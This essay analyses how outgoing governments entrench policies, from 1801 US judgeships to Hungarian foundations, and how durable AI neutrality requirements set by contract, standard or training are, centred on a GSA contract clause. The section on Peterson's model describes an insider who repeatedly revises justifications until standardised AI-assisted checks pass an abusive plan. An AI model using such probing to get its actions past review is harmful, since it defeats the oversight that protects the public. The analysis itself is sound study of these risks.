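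The April surge in rules was a response to the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress quickly cancel recent rules if both houses and the president agree. A new Congress can use it on rules from the last months of the old one, so the safest time to finish a controversial rule is the spring before the election. The Center calls the surge strategic and says it protected the most controversial and costly rules from the act.

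Biden's agencies planned many regulatory actions for the end of his term. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Biden's Midnight Unified Agenda* lists 126 active rulemakings in the most significant category, with 53 steps planned for December 2024 and January 2025, 18 of them only proposals. The center's *2024 Regulatory Year in Review* reported a rise in December, but the full data later showed a much smaller midnight increase than under Bush or Obama.

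### The innocent explanations

Outgoing officials generally say that they are finishing long-planned work, and the evidence mostly supports them. GAO found that 71 percent of the late rules under Clinton, 88 percent under Bush, 95 percent under Obama and 87 percent under Trump had appeared in the government's published agenda the previous spring, months before the election. Under the first three presidents, agencies were also more likely to have published a proposal for comment before a late rule than before an ordinary one. Trump's agencies did so for 64 percent of late rules and 77 percent of others, though several of the late rules that skipped this step were emergency pandemic rules.

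Rules issued in a president's final months don't look especially rushed. Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the "Midnight Rule" Boogeyman* found that rules completed at the end of the Clinton and Bush administrations had taken longer to write, and spent longer under White House review, than the average rule. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that was arguing against a bill to restrict midnight rules. But GAO, which took no side, found that about a quarter of rules missed a requirement of the Congressional Review Act, such as the waiting period, whether or not they came in a president's final months.

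Many of the rules also have little to do with anyone's values. The health department published 18 of Trump's 67 late rules, more than any other department, and much of its routine work is setting what Medicare and Medicaid pay doctors and hospitals.

So most midnight rules were already in progress before the election. They may still be attempts at entrenchment, because a president who wants to protect a policy has time only for rules that are nearly ready. The published agenda can show that officials planned a rule before the election, but not whether they would have finished it by January if their party had won.

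Midnight rules are often a poor way to bind the next government. *Week in Regulation*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, counts 23 Congressional Review Act resolutions that the Congress elected in 2024 passed into law, cancelling a series of Biden's rules. Rules finished earlier were not safe either, because agencies can still undo them through the ordinary, slower process. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) lists nursing home staffing requirements, which Biden's officials completed in spring 2024, among the rules that Trump's officials repealed in 2025.

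### The United States, 1801 and 1802

At the end of 1800, John Adams and his Federalists knew they had lost the presidency and Congress to Thomas Jefferson's Republicans, but they held power until 4 March 1801. On 13 February, Adams signed a Judiciary Act that created 16 judgeships on new circuit courts, and he spent his last weeks in office filling them. Federal judges serve for life, so Jefferson could not dismiss them. The act also cut the Supreme Court from six seats to five at the next vacancy, which would have given Jefferson one fewer appointment.

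Court reform also had an innocent explanation. Supreme Court justices hated having to travel long distances to hear trials, and Adams had asked for reform in December 1799, before he knew he would lose.

The Republicans got rid of the judges by abolishing their courts. The repeal passed the Senate by 16 votes to 15 and became law on 8 March 1802. Congress then cancelled the Supreme Court's next session, so the justices couldn't hear a challenge before 1803. When they did, in *Stuart v. Laird*, they upheld the new arrangements but avoided deciding whether Congress could end a judge's life appointment by abolishing the court.

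The same defeated government also appointed a chief justice who served for 34 years. In January 1801 the Senate confirmed John Marshall, Adams's secretary of state, who held the post until he died in 1835, through the presidencies of Jefferson and four of his successors. His court greatly strengthened the national government, as the Federalists had wanted. Unlike the new judges, Marshall sat on a court that the Constitution requires, and removing him would have taken a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

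### Poland, 2015

Poland's governing coalition, led by the centrist Civic Platform, lost the presidency in May 2015 and was behind in the polls for the parliamentary election on 25 October. In June it passed a law that let the sitting parliament fill every seat on the Constitutional Tribunal that would fall vacant that year. On 8 October parliament elected five judges to nine-year terms. Three would replace judges whose terms ended on 6 November, before the new parliament met, and two would replace judges whose terms ended in December, after it had met.

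The conservative party Law and Justice won the election outright. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same party, refused to swear in any of the five judges the old parliament had elected. The new parliament declared their election void and chose five judges of its own on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them during the night. A few hours later the Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had been entitled to elect only three of its five judges, but those three never took their seats.

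The outgoing coalition claimed two seats it had no right to, which gave its rivals an argument for taking all five. Law and Justice might have attacked the Tribunal anyway, since it later attacked other parts of the judiciary. But it could say the other side had started it, and it did so for years.

### Germany, 2024 and 2025

German politicians had watched what happened in Poland. Until December 2024, a simple majority could change many of the rules that protected the Federal Constitutional Court, such as judges' 12-year terms and the ban on re-election, because they were in an ordinary statute. In July 2024 the three governing parties and the main opposition, the Christian Democrats, agreed to move these rules into the constitution, with a future majority led by the far-right AfD in mind.

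The coalition collapsed in November. On 19 December, three days after Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a vote of confidence, the Bundestag passed the amendment by 600 votes to 69. The parties left out the requirement for a two-thirds majority to elect a judge, which stayed in the ordinary statute. Writing it into the constitution would have given a large AfD group a permanent power to block appointments.

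In the second German case, it was the election winners who hurried to change the borrowing rules before the new parliament met. The Christian Democrats came first on 23 February 2025, but the AfD and the Left together won 216 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block any constitutional change. Such a change needs a two-thirds majority, and the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens would have been seven votes short. The three parties therefore recalled the old Bundestag, which remained in office until the new one met on 25 March. The Constitutional Court refused to stop the vote, and on 18 March the old Bundestag voted to exempt most defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing and to allow a separate fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure.

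The new government took office in May under the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, with the Social Democrats as partners, and used the new borrowing powers at once. It did not want to repeal either amendment, because its parties had voted for both.

### Hungary, 2021 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament in 2010. It used this majority to write a new constitution and to put subjects such as the courts and elections into laws that only a two-thirds vote could change. Fidesz wasn't facing defeat at that point. Fear of defeat is a more plausible motive for what it did in 2021, when it moved universities and a great deal of state property into formally independent foundations. An election was a year away, and the main opposition parties had united to contest it.

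444.hu's *A kormány belenyúl a NER párhuzamos valóságába* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how Fidesz protected these foundations. Their boards included many politicians, and members served for life and chose their own successors. Outsiders had no real legal way to control the foundations. One of them, the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, which trained talent for Fidesz, received more than 500 billion forints in assets.

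Fidesz won in 2022, so it didn't need the protection for another four years. Before the April 2026 election, its government committed more money to foundations. According to 444.hu, a minister signed a funding contract worth 261 billion forints with a research foundation. Népszava's *Megszűnik a Demeter Szilárd által vezetett Magyar Kultúráért Alapítvány* reports a grant of 9 billion forints to a culture foundation, whose chairman said after the election that he would return it if the new government wanted it.

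The opposition party Tisza won with enough seats to amend the constitution. By mid-June parliament had voted on an amendment that declared the foundations' property national wealth and let the government abolish them. Népszava's *Itt a vége, az MCC mellett két hét múlva felszámolják Áder, Schmidt* reports that the government decided in July that the 16 foundations that didn't run universities would close at the end of that month, and those that did would close on 1 August 2027. Népszava's *Görög Márta bejelentette, hogy a kekvákból csak az állami vagyon kerül vissza* reports that the justice minister later gave 31 August as the target for taking back the first group's state assets.

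Some of Fidesz's changes may survive. The state audit office put the property that could return at about 3,000 billion forints, but the foundations may have spent or hidden part of it, according to Transparency International Hungary's legal director, quoted in Népszava. The newspaper adds that people who benefited from Orbán's system still hold senior posts at many universities. Private co-founders can also keep a foundation going with their share of the assets, according to 444.hu's *Elszámolási biztos veszi leltárba a kekvák vagyonát* (2026).

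### Why some measures lasted

| Measure | What it took to undo | Did the successor have it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American circuit judgeships, 1801 | An ordinary statute | Yes | Repealed after 13 months |
| Marshall's appointment, 1801 | Impeachment and two-thirds of the Senate | No | Lasted until 1835 |
| Five Polish judges, 2015 | A president willing to refuse the oath | Yes | None took a seat |
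| German court amendment, 2024 | Two-thirds of both chambers | No | Kept |
| German borrowing amendment, 2025 | Two-thirds of both chambers | No | Kept and used |
| Hungarian foundations, 2021 | Two-thirds of parliament | Yes | Closures ordered in 2026 |

The most obvious difference is whether the winners had enough legislative votes to undo the lock. A government has to choose its lock before it knows the election result. A two-thirds rule would have stopped a Tisza government with a narrow majority, but Tisza won a large one and the rule did almost nothing. Fidesz had made such a result more likely through its own electoral system, which gave the largest party a big bonus in seats. In 2014 that system turned about 45 percent of the vote into two-thirds of parliament. A government can misjudge q₁, the chance of reversal with the lock in place in the formula above, because it expects a narrow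 defeat and suffers a heavy one.

A measure is also more likely to last if the outgoing government can complete it alone. Marshall was already chief justice when Jefferson took office. The Polish judges, by contrast, needed a president from the other side to swear them in. Adams's administration signed and sealed William Marbury's commission as a justice of the peace but did not deliver it in time, and Jefferson's officials withheld it. If this carries over to AI, a contract still unsigned at the handover, or a standard that a new minister has to publish, is of little use to the government that drafted it.

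The German amendments had the broadest support of the measures in the table, and they are the only ones the next government wanted to keep. They are therefore weak evidence that a losing government can bind an unwilling successor. The Social Democrats and Greens worked with Merz's Christian Democrats to bind other parties, either a possible future AfD majority or the AfD and the Left in the new parliament.

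Outside pressure can also make an entrenched arrangement cost more to keep than to abolish. The European Union had frozen a large part of Hungary's funding and excluded the foundation-run universities from programmes such as the student exchange scheme Erasmus, partly because nobody could hold the foundations to account. The new Tisza government had to act by the end of August 2026 or lose some of the money for good. Life terms and boards that chose their own members protected the foundations on paper, but they were also among the reasons for the EU's objections, and so gave the government a strong motive to abolish the foundations quickly.

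### Retaliation

Several of these attempts left the losing side worse off than if the measure had only been reversed. In Poland, the outgoing coalition could have had three judges on the Tribunal if the president had respected the law, but it ended up with none. In the United States, the Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act, cancelled a session of the Supreme Court, and in 1804 impeached Justice Samuel Chase, an outspoken Federalist, though the Senate acquitted him. In Hungary, Tisza moved against the foundations and at the same time proposed limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, which would stop Orbán from returning.

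De Figueiredo's model of a truce between rival parties predicts this sort of punishment. But it is hard to know how much of the punishment the late measures caused. A government is most tempted to entrench its preferences when it expects its rival to be ruthless, and a ruthless rival might have behaved the same way without provocation. Jefferson's party disliked the Federalist judges long before February 1801. Orbán had been in power for 16 years, and the foundations were one of many grievances against him.

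An outgoing government should still include retaliation in K, what it loses by building the lock, and expect harsher retaliation if it overreaches. Poland is the best evidence, because the Tribunal separated the lawful part of the move from the unlawful part, and the election winners retaliated against both.

### The cases nobody remembers

The table above can't give a reliable success rate, since people remember these cases because something dramatic happened. If a defeated government quietly adds a rule to a statute and the next government never removes it, the rule soon looks like normal law and historians rarely write about it. They also rarely write about governments that expected to lose and did nothing, or that tried and failed to pass a measure.

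The distortion can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose losing governments make 100 late attempts to bind their successors, and the successors reverse 30. If people remember 80 percent of the reversals, because there was a fight, but only 10 percent of the attempts that quietly survived, they will remember 24 reversals and seven survivals. They will then think more than three-quarters of such attempts fail, when 30 percent do. The bias could also run the other way if people mostly remember the surviving measures that still annoy them.

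GAO's figures partly avoid the problem because they cover every economically significant rule in the periods they compare. But they cover only four presidents and don't track what happened to the rules afterwards. Ginsburg and Versteeg cover nearly every country, but only one kind of measure. A proper estimate would require listing all outgoing majorities in a set of countries, recording everything they adopted in their last months, and tracking each measure over the next ten years, with similar mid-term measures for comparison. No such study has turned up for any policy field.

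## How hard it is to undo AI values set by law, order, contract or standard

If the opposition in the opening example takes office, it may need votes, money or someone else's agreement to repeal a statute or get out of a contract. The details below are mostly American because the United States moved one rule on AI neutrality from a presidential order into a clause in federal contracts in about fifteen months.

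### Statutes

Repealing a federal statute takes the same steps as passing one, including the president's signature or a veto override, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A defeated party that still has 41 senators can therefore usually block the repeal of a statute on AI values. Those steps also make such a statute hard to pass, as supporters of bills to preempt state AI laws found in 2025.

A Congress can't stop later ones from repealing a law by writing a ban on repeal into it. Every Congress has the same lawmaking power under the Constitution, so the next one can repeal the ban along with the rest of the law. Britain's Parliament has the same freedom. A 2011 act generally required two-thirds of the House of Commons to agree to an early election. In 2019, after Boris Johnson's government had repeatedly failed to get two-thirds, Parliament brought about an early election by passing a new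 act, which needed only a simple majority.

In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), John Marshall, whom the outgoing Federalists had made chief justice in 1801, accepted that one legislature can't reduce the powers of the next. But his court also held that a new legislature can't undo a completed deal, even though it can change the state's laws. In 1795 Georgia's legislature had sold a vast area of land to companies that had bribed many of its members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith.

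A president can also ignore a statute without repealing it. In January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, three days after the Supreme Court had upheld the law. A statute on AI neutrality would be even easier to neglect, because officials would have to write the tests and check the models.

### Orders, memos and rules

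A president can issue an executive order alone, and the next president can revoke it the same way. An order mainly directs the executive branch and cannot override state law by itself, which limits what Trump could do with Executive Order 14365, his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

Memos from the White House budget office are nearly as easy to replace. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes them as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. Trump's officials took ten weeks to replace Biden's memo on how agencies use AI. They could have cancelled it sooner, but they wanted their own procedures in its place.

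An agency rule takes much longer, often a year or more, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect and answer comments, and publish a final version. A successor who wants to repeal the rule has to go through the same process and give reasons that hold up in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because officials had not properly explained the decision. Congress can sometimes overturn recent rules faster through the Congressional Review Act.

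Even a memo is occasionally hard to withdraw, because people have come to rely on it. A 2012 memo offered protection from deportation to immigrants who had arrived illegally as children. Trump's officials tried to end the programme in 2017, but the Supreme Court blocked them in 2020, partly because they had not considered how people had built their lives around it. An AI supplier that had paid to adapt its model might try a similar argument. Its case would probably be weaker, because its contract would already include terms for the government to end the deal.

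A class deviation needs only one official's signature. At the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, the senior procurement executive signs a memo (GSA, 2026). Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may use the new text immediately and must use it from a set date. The public comments later, when the formal rule is proposed.

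The office that issued a deviation can withdraw it with another memo. The Commerce Department (2025) used one memo to rescind fourteen earlier procurement memos and replace them with a single deviation. DOD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) took effect immediately in July and replaced a version less than five weeks old.

### Contracts

A contracting officer can put a new clause into a contract before signing it. Changing a signed contract usually requires the supplier's agreement, and under GSA's rules the officer has to offer something in return. GSA can also send the same change to many suppliers at once. It uses these mass modifications to keep terms consistent across long-running contracts at different stages, according to JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover*.

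A new government will find it easier to delete a burdensome neutrality clause than to replace it with an equally demanding one of its own, because suppliers will gladly agree to do less. If it wants them to retrain their models to a different standard, it may have to pay them or wait for the contracts to come up for renewal.

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows how a government can make a later change of policy expensive. In the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings banks to take over failing ones but lacked the money to pay them, so they promised favourable accounting instead. A buyer could treat the amount by which a failed bank's debts exceeded its assets as an asset, called goodwill, and for decades count it towards the capital it had to hold. In 1989 Congress passed a law that ended this treatment. Three of the banks that sued no longer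 had enough capital, and regulators seized two of them.

The Court held, seven to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress had been free to change the law, but according to the lead opinion, the government had promised to bear the cost of a change. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million.

An outgoing government could try to copy this with AI by promising a developer that federal neutrality terms would stay the same for ten years, and that the government would pay for retraining if they changed. A successor could still change the terms, but it would have to pay for the retraining. The official making the promise would need legal authority, and the contract would have to be clear about who carries the risk. Courts can also excuse the government when a general law, passed for public reasons, happens to make a contract impossible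 to perform. They are much less willing to do so when the law is aimed at freeing the government from its own promises.

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the Winstar deals were not ordinary purchases. Federal purchase contracts normally let the government terminate "for convenience", meaning it can end the contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It then pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work.

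Outgoing officials can't remove the government's right to cancel a contract just by leaving out the clause that grants it. In G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), the government had cancelled a contract for army housing in Louisiana. Procurement regulations required a termination clause but the contract had none, so a federal court read one into it and refused to award lost profits. A supplier can still challenge a termination made in bad faith, though bad faith is hard to prove.

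Many long federal contracts also commit the government to just one year, followed by several optional years that it alone can choose to add. A new administration can let such a contract lapse. The ten-year contract in the opening example would therefore be much easier to undo in the United States than in a country whose government had committed to all ten years.

Current AI contracts also cost little to cancel. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up to GSA's AI deals, under which an agency could get a licence for an advanced model for $1 or less. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that in early 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use, GSA ended its agreement with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the administration told agencies to phase Claude out. Anthropic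 sued, so ending a contract quickly can still lead to a court case.

Replacing a model that staff use every day is harder, because agencies have to move their data and rebuild the software around it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that GSA's new contract terms cover exit planning and data transfer. The Trump administration has therefore made it easier for its successor to leave any one supplier.

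### Standards and appointments

The US government fully controls the standards that its own agency, NIST, writes. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. International bodies such as ISO write standards through committees drawn from many countries, often taking about three years, and no single government can rewrite the result. A government can stop requiring such a standard in its contracts, but companies may keep using it because customers elsewhere expect it.

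The parts of a standard that neither side objects to are more likely to survive. NIST published its AI framework under Biden, and Trump's White House attacked the parts it considered political. But GSA's 2026 clause still uses the framework's list of tasks involved in building AI, such as designing and deploying it, to decide which subcontractors have to comply, according to Mondaq (2026).

The contract clause cites version 1.0 of the framework, so a new version would not obviously change suppliers' duties. GSA's regulation, by contrast, treats a reference to an executive order as including any later amendments. If a rule relies on an order, a new president may therefore be able to change what the rule requires by amending the order, without changing the rule's text.

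Appointments are quick to make if the Senate cooperates, since nominees need only a simple majority. How long appointees last depends mostly on whether the next president can dismiss them. NIST's director has no legal protection from dismissal. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 law limits the reasons for removing them. But Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly widened presidents' power over such agencies. A fixed term on a body that oversees AI is therefore much weaker protection than a judge's life tenure. Presidents can neither appoint nor dismiss most members of international standards committees.

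### Speed against durability

The table gives rough figures for the American federal government. The last column is a judgement about a successor that dislikes the measure and lacks 60 votes in the Senate.

| Instrument | Time to make it | What the successor must do | Time to undo it | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Months or years | Pass a repeal | Months, if it has the votes | High |
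| Executive order | Days | Sign a new order | A day | Low |
| Budget office memo | Weeks or months | Issue a new memo | Days or weeks | Low |
| Agency rule | A year or more | Make a new rule and defend it in court | A year or more | Medium |
| Class deviation | Days, once drafted | Issue a new memo | Days | Low |
| Clause in a signed contract | Days or months | Agree a change, let the contract lapse or terminate it | Days to a year | Low, unless leaving is expensive |
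| International technical standard | About three years | Stop requiring it | Days to drop it, years to rewrite it | Medium |
| Appointment | Weeks or months | Dismiss the person or wait | Days to years | Depends on the power to dismiss |

If one person can issue a measure quickly, one person can usually withdraw it quickly too. The exceptions, such as a contract with a large exit payment or an appointee whom nobody can dismiss, deserve the most attention in a government's last months, because the government can arrange them quickly but its successor will need much longer to undo them.

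### The federal neutrality requirement

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle is that models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. The neutrality principle is that they should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

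Vought turned this into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they were also to add the neutrality terms to existing contracts before extending them. Suppliers had to provide basic documents, such as their usage policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model. Agencies could also ask about system prompts, content filters or the results of bias tests, but were to avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a supplier refused to fix a violation, the agency could end the contract for default, which is worse for the supplier than termination for convenience.

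The memo relies heavily on what suppliers disclose. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting them evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Unless the budget director decides otherwise, the memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, more than a year before Trump's term ends. An administration trying to bind its successor would hardly set the memo to expire by default during its own term.

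GSA then drafted a standard clause for its contracts. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It also required suppliers to follow, as far as possible, any new budget office directives on AI issued during the contract. This would have let whoever ran the budget office, including a successor, change what the government expected of a model without renegotiating the contract.

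GSA planned to add the clause through a mass modification and at first allowed two weeks for comments. Kelsey Hayes, a procurement lawyer, said she didn't think she had seen anything so substantive attempted this way, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. After companies objected, GSA extended the deadline and put off the change.

The revised draft of 17 June was narrower in most respects but stricter on neutrality. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) explains that suppliers now had to ensure that their models complied, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts". GSA removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but listed the ways a supplier might introduce ideology, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.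 It also dropped a March provision that would have stopped models from refusing government requests because of the supplier's policies.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. On 28 September it issued the final clause as a class deviation, with most of the neutrality language removed. According to FedScoop, the new duty is to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty.

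| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems generally | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature |
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts" to meet the neutrality principles | Ensure the model meets them | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on ideological slant | Yes, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example | Yes, with a list of methods | No express ban |
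| Government runs its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government can suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing the model | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define, and gained a broader right to suspend them. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude whatever views they dislike. Suppliers must still show on request how they test for the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer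 lists them.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that GSA could not abandon the requirement altogether because the executive order remains in force. She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to older contracts. GSA says a formal rule will follow. If GSA hasn't issued that rule by January 2029, a new president could revoke the order on the first day, the new budget director could withdraw the memo if it was still in force, and GSA could rescind the deviation. GSA would then send suppliers a modification deleting the clause from existing contracts. This might take months, but officials could stop running the tests immediately. None of these steps would need Congress, but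 they wouldn't remove what suppliers had already trained into their models.

### Whether the timing suggests a rush

The clause took effect fifteen days before the midterm elections, which the president's party lost. The government weakened its neutrality terms just then, which would be surprising if governments facing defeat hurry to entrench their AI values.

This is some evidence that GSA was not rushing. It had a strict draft in June and could have issued it. Instead, it removed most of the language that expressed the administration's own idea of neutrality, and it used an instrument that a successor can cancel with a memo. The work had also started long before the election. GSA first circulated a draft in January, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition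 of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) already mentioned a deviation as a possible next step.

Some people still found the final step hasty. McSherry told FedScoop that GSA should have completed the formal process first, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, said he didn't know why the timetable had sped up. Tillipman, however, thought GSA had given industry enough chance to comment, and thought the government had gone too long without adequate protections.

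ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that GSA's memo dates approval of the section to July, although comments stayed open until 3 August. The discrepancy is unexplained, but GSA probably settled the wording after July, because the final text includes changes that commenters had asked for. The date alone is not good evidence that GSA ignored the comments or was rushing to finish before the election.

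But the case is a weak test of the theory, because Trump keeps control of GSA until January 2029 and had little reason to rush a contract clause in 2026. Complaints from suppliers are enough to explain why GSA softened the clause.

The softer clause may also last longer than the June draft would have, because a new administration has little reason to delete a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy, and suppliers have less reason to lobby against it. Its meaning could still change. Anex-Ries warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the clause broadly, although he thought the final version left less room for this.

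The next two years will provide better evidence. In December 2027 the budget director must decide whether to extend the memo. GSA may also turn the deviation into a formal rule, which would take a successor much longer to remove. If GSA restores the June wording in that rule after the president's party falls behind in the polls in 2028, a rush to entrench will be a much more convincing explanation.

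### A lock that the successor can use

Even if the AI values a government entrenches stay in place, they can end up serving the next government. Peterson uses a formal model to show how this could happen with AI-assisted procedures, but the model does not measure what any real government has done.

At the first of the model's three stages, the state sets safeguards that change slowly, including limits on who can use a system and independent bodies that hear challenges. At the second, institutions choose how much official work to run through AI-assisted procedures, which Peterson calls scale, and how far to standardise the checks on that work, which he calls codification. The danger comes at the third stage, if the new executive is an autocrat who wants to weaken the limits on their own power.

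The law clearly permits some actions and clearly forbids others, but many fall in between. Officials still have to decide those cases, so the procedure passes or flags each one, and a flag means delay, revision or refusal. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface", meaning alignment with law and procedure, not AI alignment in the usual sense.

An autocrat inside the government can learn where this boundary lies. Suppose they want a regulator to investigate their opponents. They submit a plan, see it flagged, change the justification and try again until the plan passes. If dozens of officials checked plans using their own judgement, their answers would vary, and somebody might refuse or talk to a journalist. Standard checks produce the same result each time, so a justification that works once will probably work again, perhaps in other agencies too.

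In the main version of the model, the intensity of this hidden abuse is

μ = μ₀ + ηxs

Here x is scale and s is codification, both measured from 0 to 1 in the example below. The risk that exists without standardised AI procedures is μ₀, and η is the extra risk they create, which stronger safeguards reduce. The chance that hidden abuse succeeds at least once is 1 − e^(−μ). Open abuse, in which the autocrat simply breaks the rules, succeeds with probability A. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

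1 − (1 − A)e^(−μ)

Codification lowers A, because clear rules and records make open violations easier to catch, but it also raises μ. The first rules and records prevent a lot of blatant abuse, and later ones prevent less. More codification can therefore eventually increase the total risk, which is Peterson's codification dilemma.

To illustrate the turn with invented numbers, let μ₀ = 0.05, η = 0.5, x = 0.8 and A = 0.6(1 − s)².

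| Codification | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that hidden abuse succeeds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 22% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 28% | 32% |
| 1 | 0% | 36% | 36% |

The total is lowest when codification is about 0.69. If AI handled only an eighth as much of the work, the total would be lowest at about 0.96, so nearly all the standardisation would still be worth having. The dilemma therefore mainly affects governments that use AI on a large scale.

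In an extension of the model, Peterson separates auditability, which helps outsiders see what officials did, from the kind of standardisation that lets insiders reuse a successful trick. More auditability reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, while more of this standardisation increases it or leaves it unchanged. Real reforms usually bring both, but Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records.

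Peterson accepts that clearer rules could weaken or even remove the effect if they settled doubtful cases fast enough to leave an autocrat little to exploit. He thinks they often won't, because some disputes are about values and no procedure can settle them. What "ideological content" means in GSA's clause looks like a dispute of this kind.

Governments that expand AI-assisted work tend to face pressure to codify more, because people can review only so many cases. Suppose officials have time to check 5 percent of all cases by hand. If AI handles 10 percent of cases, they can check half of those. If it handles 80 percent, they can check only about 6 percent of those and must leave the rest to fixed rules.

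This also makes the arrangement hard to unwind. After a budget crisis or a surge in demand, a later democratic government inherits procedures that its offices use every day. It wants to keep the records and remove the features that make tricks reusable, but rebuilding costs more when more offices depend on the system. It may stop making repairs once the next one seems to cost more than it is worth, which would leave the risk higher than if it had built the system from scratch. Unlike the instruments in the earlier table, these procedures can last without any legal protection because they are expensive to replace.

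Applying all this to AI values requires a further inference, because Peterson studies an autocrat who weakens democratic checks, not a rival party with a different idea of neutrality. The two cases are similar in what the successor inherits. Under GSA's March draft, the government could run its own automated tests on a model at any time without showing them to the supplier. Secret tests make it harder for suppliers to learn what passes, but the officials who run them would know, and so would their successors.

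Peterson expects the effect to be strongest where AI is part of important approval decisions and many agencies reuse the same checks. It should be weaker where AI only gives advice or where the people who review a decision are separate from those who carry it out. He suggests testing the model after a change of government, when agencies with more automated procedures should see more contested actions get through review than similar agencies with fewer.

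## How hard it is to undo AI values trained into models

Cancelling GSA's contract clause would not change the models suppliers have already trained. How much that matters depends on whether suppliers would train a government's preference into their models and whether that preference would persist through further training and into the next generation of models.

### From a contract term to a model's answers

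Suppose the supplier in the opening example accepts the ministers' definition of neutrality. Its staff first turn the definition into instructions in the model specification, such as how to describe each party's position on gun control. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that developers who write values as plain text rely on the model to interpret them. These developers also have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations.

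The staff then prepare the training. In supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, the model learns to imitate sample answers written by people or an older model. In preference optimisation, which usually comes next, it learns to favour the better answer in each pair. A grader, either a person or another model with written instructions, decides which is better. After testing, the developer releases the model, sometimes in different versions for different customers.

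| Step | What the government can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or political pressure | Set terms, offer money, threaten to stop buying | Accept, bargain or refuse |
| Model specification | Ask to see it and demand changes | Write it and decide which principles take priority |
| Training data and graders | Ask for a summary, object to particular sources | Choose the examples and instruct the graders |
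| Post-training | Set a test that the finished model must pass | Choose the method and run the training |
| Release | Test the model, reject it or suspend its use | Decide who gets which version and whether to publish the weights |

The ministers can specify a result and test for it, but they have little control over how the supplier achieves it. The cheapest way to pass may be to add a line to the system prompt. On its first day in office, the opposition could then have the supplier remove the definition by deleting that line, because it was never trained into the model. A government that wants the definition to be harder to remove has to pay for training, and should probably test the model without the system prompt. If it builds its own model, or adapts one with public weights, it can carry out every step itself.

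### The American military and Claude

The defence department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude is a useful test of how far a very large customer can push a developer.

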